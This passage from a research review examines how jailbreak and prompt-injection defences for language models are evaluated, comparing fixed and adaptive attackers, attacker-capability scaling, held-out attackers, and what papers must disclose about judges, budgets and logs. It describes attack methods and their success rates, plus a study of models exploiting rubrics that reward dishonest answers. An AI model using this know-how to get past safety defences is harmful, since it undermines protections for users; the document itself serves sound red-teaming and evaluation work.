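Besides being adapted to the defence, the new attacks searched longer and learned from the target's responses, whereas many of the original tests used a fixed set of prompts. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Results for MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, give a rough idea of how much each factor matters. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge. General-purpose search therefore accounted for most of the success against MELON, and a strong standard attack would have exposed the weakness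 without being tailored to the defence.

On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition succeeded on all of them. Because this compares one program with a crowd of more than 500 people, it shows what the best available attack could do but is weaker evidence of the value of human skill at equal effort.

Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the automated attacks optimised a prompt or inserted text instead of a conversation. The general warning should still apply to multi-turn jailbreaks, but the percentages don't transfer.

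Success rates above 90% also make it hard to rank defences. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence works at all, so they assumed an attacker with large resources and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. If two models can both be broken eventually, comparing them means measuring how much effort each one takes to break, which requires attacks with equal budgets. The strongest attack is the right test for a developer who relies on a safeguard to prevent a catastrophe, but a well-chosen fixed attacker may be more useful to a customer choosing between models that all have some weakness.

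### How attackers age

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues measured how an attacker's success depends on its ability relative to the target's. They fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse to attack, and ran them against 29 targets on 50 HarmBench goals. They used four attack methods, including Crescendo, and kept the highest success rate for each of the more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

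If $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the median trend across targets is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)]-0.79,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An attacker scoring 62%, about the level of the best one in the study, would have the success rates in the middle column below. The last column gives the prediction for an attacker scoring 80%.

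| Target's score | Attacker scoring 62% | Attacker scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 83% |
| 62% | 31% | 68% |
| 80% | 9% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

The older attacker still ranks the targets in the same order, because every target in this calculation follows the same curve. But on 50 goals, it would succeed only about three more times against the target scoring 80% than against the one scoring 90%. The stronger attacker would succeed about ten more times, a difference that is much easier to distinguish from chance. A fixed attacker therefore stops being useful first for the newest models, which are usually the ones people most want to compare.

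Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median trend. Their safety training may have been unusually effective, or it may have protected them mainly against these four kinds of attack. If so, their shortfall would be unusually large and the ranking would overstate their robustness. The relative success of the attack methods also varied by target. Crescendo did comparatively well on the more robust ones, although PAIR and TAP did better overall with the same number of queries.

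Attack methods age as well as attacker models. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, had an AI coding agent improve an attack program against GPT-4.1 over 30 cycles, starting from nine known techniques. They ran it with three levels of freedom:

| What the agent could change | Average success rate in later cycles |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings, plus new prompt templates | 64% |
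| Any part of the program | 79% |

The most restricted version resembles a fixed attack with carefully tuned settings, and it missed at least 33 points of vulnerability that a redesigned program could find. Gautam and colleagues also produced two sets of 200 prompts this way, for $116 in total. The first set beat the strongest existing one by an average of 17 points on models not used in development. Low cost is therefore a weaker argument for a fixed attacker than it used to be, at least for single prompts. Nobody knows yet whether an agent could redesign a multi-turn attack as cheaply, since each trial would need a whole conversation.

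### A floor and a best known result

RobustBench combines a fixed attack with adaptive ones. It scores every model with the fixed attack under equal conditions, and a second column records the best result anyone has achieved. If $b_i$ is the best known success rate against target $i$, then $m_i \le b_i \le w_i$, so $b_i - m_i$ is the part of the shortfall $w_i - m_i$ that researchers have already discovered.

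In the invented example, the reference attacker gives 30% for A and 45% for B. If adaptive attacks later found the full 80% and 60%, readers could see from a table with both columns that A's lower reference rate doesn't make it the safer model. The column of best known rates can mislead too, because popular models attract more attackers, and a model that nobody has tried hard to break will have a best known rate close to its reference rate. Readers would have to know how much effort went into each figure.

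Croce and colleagues address this partly with a flag that AutoAttack raises when its result may be unreliable. They then run further attacks and invite others to do the same. A multi-turn standard would need its own warning sign. One possible sign is that extra queries hardly help the reference attacker on one target, even though they help it on similar models. This could mean that the target is robust or that the attacker got stuck, so it would be a good reason to try a different attack.

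For multi-turn jailbreaks, this kind of two-part reporting appears to be only a transferable idea so far.

Another option is to fix the procedure and let it adapt to each target. AutoAttack does this by running the same code every time but calculating new changes for each image. Limbach and colleagues offer IHO as a possible equivalent for language models. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a filter of unknown design, IHO succeeded on 85% of goals after training on that model, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. A version trained on a Qwen model did about as well, succeeding on 92.5%, or three more goals.

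That transfer was fortunate, because an IHO attacker trained on a weakly defended model generally did badly against robust ones, and an attacker trained on a robust model also lost effectiveness against weak ones. A standard built on IHO would therefore have to specify the training procedure and require laboratories to repeat it for each target. IHO sends only single prompts, but *Not All Turns Matter* trained attackers for multi-turn conversations and also found that they succeeded more often against Llama-3.1-8B after training on that model than after training on another. Laboratories would also have to use the same training budget, or the better-funded ones would get higher success rates.

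### Versions that overlap

New versions can keep a standard from becoming outdated as quickly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is the clearest attempt at this among jailbreak benchmarks, although it covers only single prompts. Version 0.5 introduced the comparison between plain and altered requests, version 0.7 developed a classification of attacks without releasing a benchmark, and version 1.0 ran the whole procedure. Version 1.1 is due to include more attacks, better human labels, an improved judge and a new way of choosing models.

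These are sensible improvements, but if they are all introduced at once, a change in a model's score could come from any of them. The developers can separate the causes by running the old and new attacks on the same targets with the same judge, then rescoring the saved replies with the new judge. They need several targets because the new attack may work much better than the old one against some models and no better against others.

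Zhang and colleagues' results illustrate the effect of changing the reference attacker in multi-turn tests. If CrescendoX replaced Crescendo, the measured rate would rise by 37 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash but fall by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so no single correction could convert old scores into new ones. A laboratory would have to run CrescendoX on any older model it still wanted to compare. Models that their developers had withdrawn could be compared only on their old Crescendo scores.

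Novikova and colleagues did something similar for attacker models when they ran several multi-turn jailbreak methods with both a smaller and a larger Mistral model, using the same judge. They were studying the effect of model size rather than maintaining a standard over time, but an overlap between two versions of a standard would have the same design.

New versions of the reference attacker could be released in response to evidence rather than on a fixed schedule. Panfilov and colleagues advise retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. Croce and colleagues planned to replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. Researchers could easily adapt the second rule to multi-turn attacks by running the new attacker and the current one with equal budgets on an agreed set of targets.

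### A second attacker held back

MLCommons keeps its attacks private so that companies can't train models to pass the test, but independent laboratories couldn't run a reference attacker that was fully private. Publishing one attacker and keeping a second private would avoid this problem. Everyone could use the public attacker for development and comparison, while an independent body used the private one to check whether models had been tuned to the public one.

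Suppose a new defence cuts the public attacker's success rate from 60% to 15%, but the private attacker's only from 50% to 42%. Most of the 45-point improvement is then specific to the public attacker, which the designers could see, because the private attacker's rate fell by just 8 points. If both rates had fallen by about 40 points, the designers would have much better evidence of general protection, although a third attacker might still succeed.

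*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) uses Claude Opus 5 as a fixed, held-out attacker in a related field, testing whether scoring instructions written by language models reward dishonest answers. Opus 5 also wrote some of the instructions, and it exploited its own least often, on 8% of tasks. It may have been bad at finding faults in its own work, so it is worth checking the result with another attacker. A jailbreak study would raise the same concern if the attacker and one of the targets came from the same developer. The paper cautions that its rates measure what this attacker could exploit and are not an upper limit for stronger attackers.

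Song and colleagues ran the closest thing to a held-out test for conversations, using their multi-turn scripts against two existing defences, X-Boundary and NBF-LLM. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 62.1% to 18.1% with X-Boundary and to 24.0% with NBF-LLM. On GPT-4.1-mini, NBF-LLM cut it from 71.0% to 19.4%. The defences evidently protected against attacks their designers had not chosen. But recorded messages transfer poorly and don't change after a refusal, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often. Song and colleagues also built their collection from older datasets, which the defences' designers may have known.

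A second attacker can also reveal differences between defences that perform equally well against the first. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares several ways of making a model safer, including system prompts and small changes to its weights or internal activity. The defences performed about equally well against Best-of-N, but their results began to differ under PAIR. Under Crescendo and ActorAttack, two kinds of adapter raised the share of attacks that the model resisted by about 15 and 30 points, and system prompts did much worse. However, the study used existing attacks, apparently without adapting them to the new defence, so its results don't show how well the adapters would hold up against an attacker who knew about them.

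### Distance from the best known attack

Researchers can also measure how close a reference attacker comes to the best attacks available. AttackBench does this for image classifiers, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks. AttackBench runs every attack on a model with the same query budget, then records the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. These best results form a frontier, and each attack gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it approaches the frontier across all sizes of change. The score for one model is called local optimality, and its average over many models is called global optimality.

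A version for conversations would replace the size of the change with the number of target queries. Let $S_{a,i}(q)$ be the share of goals on which attacker $a$ has succeeded against target $i$ after at most $q$ queries, and let $F_i(q)$ be the share on which at least one attack in the pool has done so. For a maximum budget $Q$, the local score would be

$$O_{a,i}=\frac{\int_0^Q S_{a,i}(q)\,dq}{\int_0^Q F_i(q)\,dq}.$$

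This ratio is the same as AttackBench's, because the area by which an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy is the area under its success curve. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool succeeded on more goals at any budget. The local scores matter more than their average for comparing targets, since a reference attacker can have a respectable average and still score very low on one target.

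Zhang and colleagues' published results are enough for a rough version of this calculation at a single budget of 20 exchanges. The table shows each attack's success rate divided by the highest rate among the three attacks on the same target.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
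| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

X-Teaming comes close to the best known result on GPT-4o but reaches only a tenth of the best known rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its average of 0.61 doesn't show that difference. CrescendoX has the most even scores, which makes it the best reference attacker of the three on these targets. But Zhang and colleagues built it from parts of the other two, and with only three related attacks in the pool, all the scores are probably too high. Adding a very different attack might lower them a lot.

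Every attack in the pool also needs the same careful judging. Anyone can confirm that an image classifier has mislabeled a changed image, but in a conversation, a judge can mistake a failed attack for a success. Each additional attack adds another chance for this mistake, so a large pool could produce a frontier made partly of errors. A separate judge or a person would have to check the successes that only one attack found.

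AttackBench also found that the same attack, an automatic form of PGD, scored 90.9% of the best possible optimality in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the function it maximised. Crescendo has many versions, so anyone choosing an existing one as the standard should first run the main ones against the same targets with the same attacker model and budget. Otherwise, a weak implementation could become the reference because it was the easiest to install.

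## What a paper has to disclose

Readers depend on each paper's description of its attacker because there is no standard attacker that researchers could cite by version, listing only their changes. Small omissions from that description can hide large effects. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. GCG succeeded on 85% of goals with the Hugging Face library's default chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, and on 77% with the template Meta recommends. The rate fell to 71% when the model ran at lower numerical precision, and to 47% without a system message.

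Three groups have recommended what papers should report. Nguyen and colleagues give the most detail in their "Minimum Record for Reproduction", which has eight headings, from the definition of success to the variation between runs. Beyer and colleagues cover datasets, implementation, budgets and judges, and want reviewers to reject papers that ignore agreed practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues, makes four recommendations: define what the study measures, choose quantities that can be meaningfully compared, check that fulfilling each test request would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack.

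All three groups write mainly about single prompts and don't ask what a multi-turn attacker retains or how a study counts goals that the attacker model refuses to pursue. Novikova and colleagues, who study conversations, want papers to state the query budget, the judge and the backtracking policy (the rules for removing failed exchanges).

### The disclosure list

Readers need to know what the researchers counted, and under what conditions, to interpret a success rate. They also need the exact prompts, code and settings to repeat the study, and a record of individual calls to recompute the result for another budget or final judge.

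The table combines the recommendations and adds one item, the attacker's refusals, which none of the groups mention. It names only first authors. The last column shows the least demanding purpose for which a reader needs each item.

| Part | Item | Who asks for it | Possible error without it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Model, version and precision | Nguyen | A weak attacker makes the target look robust | Interpret |
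| | Code, prompts and sampling settings | Nguyen, Beyer | Different programs share one name | Repeat |
| | What the attacker and target remember | Novikova | Readers assume that refusals stayed in the conversation | Interpret |
| | Refusals by the attacker model | No one | Attacks that never took place count as resistance | Interpret |
| | Goals and targets used for tuning | Beyer, Chouldechova | An attack fitted to the test looks generally strong | Interpret |
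| Target | Version, date, precision and sampling settings | Nguyen, Beyer | An updated model passes for the old one | Repeat |
| | System prompt, template and filters | Nguyen, Beyer | Readers compare a protected model with an unprotected one | Interpret |
| | Goals and the rule for choosing them | All three groups | Easy or harmless goals inflate the rate | Interpret |
| Budget | Limits on turns, retries, restarts and target queries | Nguyen, Beyer, Novikova | Extra attempts look like a better attack | Interpret |
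| | Calls and tokens for each model | Nguyen, Beyer | An expensive attack looks cheap | Interpret |
| | Plain requests with the same budget | Nguyen, Chouldechova | The attack gets credit for repetition | Interpret |
| Stopping and judging | Definition of success and rule for combining attempts | All three groups | Readers compare shares of replies with shares of goals | Interpret |
| | In-loop judge and stopping rule | Nguyen | An attack that stopped too soon looks weak | Repeat |
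| | Final judge, its prompt and its scoring code | Nguyen, Beyer, Novikova | A change in scoring looks like a change in robustness | Repeat |
| | Judge's error rates for this target and attack | All three groups | Judge errors look like differences between models | Interpret |
| | Variation between complete runs | Nguyen, Beyer | Chance looks like a real difference | Interpret |
| Saved records | Result for each goal | Nguyen | Paired comparisons are impossible | Recompute |
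| | Every call in order, with scores and decisions | Nguyen, Chouldechova | Readers have to guess the result at another budget | Recompute |

When researchers try several configurations, they should report them all, perhaps with the Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage as summaries.

A paper should publish its scoring code, because the code can decide whether a reply counts as a success. In StrongREJECT, a judge rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5. The published formula subtracts 2 from the sum and divides by 8, and Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. A reply with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If the code divided the sum by 10 instead, the same reply would score 0.6 and pass. This error could easily happen, since the thesis behind Nguyen and colleagues' paper leaves the rescaling out of its equation, and they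 say that their code still needs checking.

Beyer and colleagues show why a paper has to measure its judge's error rates on the attack and target it tests. They compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on more than five million replies and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They recommend reporting at least two common judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. That check would catch a judge that fails badly on a new kind of reply, but it can't measure a low error rate precisely. If 50 of the 100 replies are failed jailbreaks and the judge marks three of them as successful, the true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 17%.

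Even a full description doesn't guarantee that another team will get the same figure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks, and points to differences in models and settings and to the lack of a standard definition of success.

### What a call log can replace

For each call, a useful log records its place in the sequence, the model's role, the full text, the token count, any score, what the controller did next, and whether the exchange stayed in the target's conversation. The final transcript is not enough because it leaves out removed exchanges. Novikova and colleagues' attack, R³, rejected and removed about half of its messages, so about half of the target queries would be missing from its final transcript.

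With a full log, researchers can compute results for smaller budgets and have a new final judge score the saved replies without calling the target again. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards without such detailed data, and they had to run new experiments for their case study. Nguyen and colleagues kept no documented attempt histories, so their experiments don't meet this part of their list either.

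Larger budgets and different targets still require new runs, and so do some less obvious cases.

- The attacker may know its limit. R³'s prompt gives the attacker the current round and the total number of rounds, and tells it to reach the goal within that total. An attacker that expects ten rounds may still be asking harmless questions in the fifth. Cutting its log there would probably understate what it could do if it knew it had only five.
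- A smaller retry limit can change the conversation. R³ may reject ten replies in a run, after which it accepts the next one whatever its score. With a limit of three, the run would diverge from the log at the fourth rejection.
- A new judge can rescore old replies, but it can't show how the attack would have gone under its guidance. *ATTCK-R* notes that a wrong verdict in mid-conversation changes the attacker's later messages.
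- If an attacker learns from one goal to the next, as *ATTCK-R*'s does, a smaller budget would have removed some of the successes it learned from. The logs for later goals would then no longer apply.

A reference attacker could avoid the first and last problems if it didn't know its budget and started every goal with the same memory.

### Two papers checked against the list

Novikova and colleagues' paper and *ATTCK-R*, both from October 2026, include long appendices on their methods. The table covers the papers and their appendices. *ATTCK-R* links to a repository with code and data, which may include some details missing from the paper.

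| Item | Novikova and colleagues | *ATTCK-R* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Stated | Partly: model sizes, but no precision |
| Attack code, prompts and sampling | Partly: R³'s prompts in full, GOAT's changes undescribed | Partly: excerpts from the prompts |
| Memory | Stated | Partly: text and algorithm disagree |
| Attacker refusals | Missing | Partly: rates for an unused attacker |
| Tuning data | Missing | Partly: pilot runs, goals not named |
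| Target version and settings | Partly: no dated versions | Partly: no dated versions or temperature |
| Target's system prompt and filters | Missing | Stated: safety prompt in full |
| Goals | Partly: sampling rule, but no list of the 90 HarmBench goals | Partly: no selection rule for 400 HarmBench goals |
| Limits | Stated | Partly: unclear for X-Teaming |
| Calls and tokens | Partly: token totals for the ablations | Partly: tokens by component, but no target calls |
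| Plain requests | Missing | Missing |
| Definition of success | Stated | Stated |
| In-loop judge and stopping rule | Stated | Stated |
| Final judge | Stated | Partly: conflicting accounts for X-Teaming |
| Judge's error rates | Missing | Partly: overall rates only |
| Variation between runs | Partly: error bands in some figures | Partly: a margin for judge error only |
| Result for each goal | Partly: a promise to release results | Partly: data in the repository |
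| Call log | Missing | Partly: harmful details removed |

Novikova and colleagues describe attacker memory in enough detail to reveal a problem with their Crescendo baseline. They say its attacker sees the same shortened history as the target and so forgets the questions the target refused, unlike the attacker in Russinovich and colleagues' original. Their prompt also lacks the original's worked examples. If the code matches this description, the baseline lacked the kind of memory that added about 12 points to R³'s success rate in the ablation, which may partly explain Crescendo's low scores.

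The missing system prompt is harder to assess. R³'s algorithm starts with an empty conversation, which suggests that the targets had no system prompt, but the paper doesn't say so. A system prompt can make a large difference. In *ATTCK-R*, adding the paper's safety prompt cut the average success rate of GALA, an earlier multi-turn attack, from 89.6% to 60.8%.

*ATTCK-R* is unclear about what happens after a failed conversation. In the main text, the attack goes back to a promising earlier turn and continues from there, but in the printed algorithm, each retry begins with an empty history. The target sees the earlier exchanges only in the first version, so two laboratories could follow the paper and build different attacks.

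*ATTCK-R*'s narrow lead over X-Teaming, 70.6% to 67.2%, is also hard to interpret. *ATTCK-R* gets at most three conversations of eight turns, or 24 target queries. X-Teaming keeps its ten plans and gets eight turns per conversation, but the paper doesn't explain how the limit of three retries applies to ten plans. If X-Teaming could use all ten, it had at least 80 queries, and up to 400 if every rewrite went to the target. According to the appendix on judge errors, all methods used the same judge, but according to the one on baselines, X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o judge and counted scores of both 4 and 5 as severe violations. A larger query budget or a lenient threshold would favour X-Teaming and understate *ATTCK-R*'s lead, but readers can't tell whether either applied.

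Publishing the judge's error rates allowed a useful check. *ATTCK-R* assumes a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%, and uses them to correct its 70.6% average. The paper gives the answer as about 70%, but its own formula gives

$$\frac{0.706-0.12}{1-0.12-0.15} \approx 0.80.$$

Even 80% isn't a reliable correction, because the researchers measured these error rates for any violation, while the success rate counts only severe ones. Without the published figures, nobody outside the team could have found either problem.

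### Withholding and controlled access

Full disclosure can help attackers and spoil a test. For both reasons, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attack prompts, code and detailed configurations private. It also withholds the judge models, their prompts and decision thresholds, and the rules for combining their verdicts. But it publishes the scoring rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation, and the judge's measured error rates.

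Under this policy, readers can interpret the results but can't repeat or recompute them. A judge's prompt is of little use to someone planning a crime, so the main reason to withhold the judge is to prevent gaming. A company with the exact judge could train its model to write replies that pass, without making the model safer. This is a good reason to keep the judge of a public ranking private, but a much weaker one in an ordinary research paper, where other laboratories need the judge to compare their own results.

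Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could not have discovered that MLCommons had used one of its target models to write attack prompts, because the list of attacks is private.

MLCommons tries to limit this drawback through controlled access. It keeps the prompts, replies, human labels and scores, and makes them available to authorised auditors and researchers. It also suggests confidential appendices, secure repositories and timestamped submissions so that others can verify private evidence. It reports that one member organisation has reviewed the attack code so far. That is better than no review, but a member is not fully independent, and MLCommons decides whom to authorise.

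Controlled access lets a reviewer confirm a published success rate, but a laboratory that wants to test next year's model needs its own working copy of the attacker. A reference attacker's configuration therefore has to be public, or at least available to any competent laboratory on the same terms. Releasing a version of Crescendo this way would add little risk, because Microsoft already publishes one in PyRIT.

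Successful conversations are riskier to release because they contain working attack messages and sometimes dangerous answers. *ATTCK-R* removes operational details from the conversations it releases, but then another judge can't score the full replies. A better compromise would be to publish the counts, scores and decisions for every call, and share the full text only with approved researchers. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the private file would also let reviewers confirm that nobody has altered it.

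*ATTCK-R* calls for controlled facilities in which researchers can attack frontier models, and opposes the wide distribution of attack tools, but its own code is available through the repository for research and defensive use. Until such facilities exist, researchers who want others to repeat their work have few alternatives to sharing their code. Conferences could help by having a reviewer inspect a confidential appendix. Beyer and colleagues want organisers to make reproducibility requirements mandatory and specific to each field, and such an inspection would be a natural requirement for jailbreak research.

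### A sample record

The record below describes an invented study of one attacker and one target. The attacker gets three conversations of up to eight target queries each, for a limit of 24 queries. The final judge accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures, so the measured success rate of 42% corrects to (0.42 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 44%.

Readers could compare the result with a study that allowed only eight queries, because the attacker isn't told its limits and the log shows the success rate after eight queries. To find the rate for 40 queries, they would have to run the attack again.

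| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker model | Open-weight model A, 32 billion parameters, revision 3, 16-bit precision |
| Attack code, prompts and sampling | Crescendo, public code version 2.1, original prompts, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 500 tokens per message |
| Memory | The attacker keeps refused questions and the target does not; nothing carries over between conversations or goals; the attacker doesn't know its limits |
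| Attacker refusals | 23 refusals; three in a row end a conversation; two goals never attempted, counted as failures |
| Tuning data | 20 separate goals and a different target |
| Target version and settings | Model B through its API, version of 14 September 2026, temperature 1, complete replies |
| Target's system prompt and filters | System prompt published in full; provider's filters active |
| Goals | 200 listed goals; two reviewers confirmed that fulfilling each would break the provider's policy |
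| Limits per goal | 3 conversations, each with up to 5 turns and 3 retries; at most 24 target queries |
| Calls | Target 2,920; attacker 2,943; in-loop judge 2,920; final judge 198; tokens for each in the log |
| Plain requests | 3% with one try, 19% with up to 24 tries |
| Definition of success | Share of goals for which the final judge accepts the one reply submitted |
| In-loop judge and stopping rule | Model C, published prompt; stops at a score of 5 out of 5 or when the budget runs out, then submits the highest-scoring reply |
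| Final judge | Model D, revision 1, published prompt and scoring code |
| Judge's error rates | On 100 labelled replies from this study, accepted 36 of 40 successes and 3 of 60 failures |
| Result | 84 of 200 goals, or 42% (95% interval 35% to 49%); about 44% after correction |
| Variation between runs | Two further complete runs gave 39% and 43% |
| Smaller budgets, from the log | 27% after 8 target queries, 37% after 16 |
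| Result for each goal | Public |
| Call log | Counts, scores and decisions public; full text available to approved researchers; fingerprint published |
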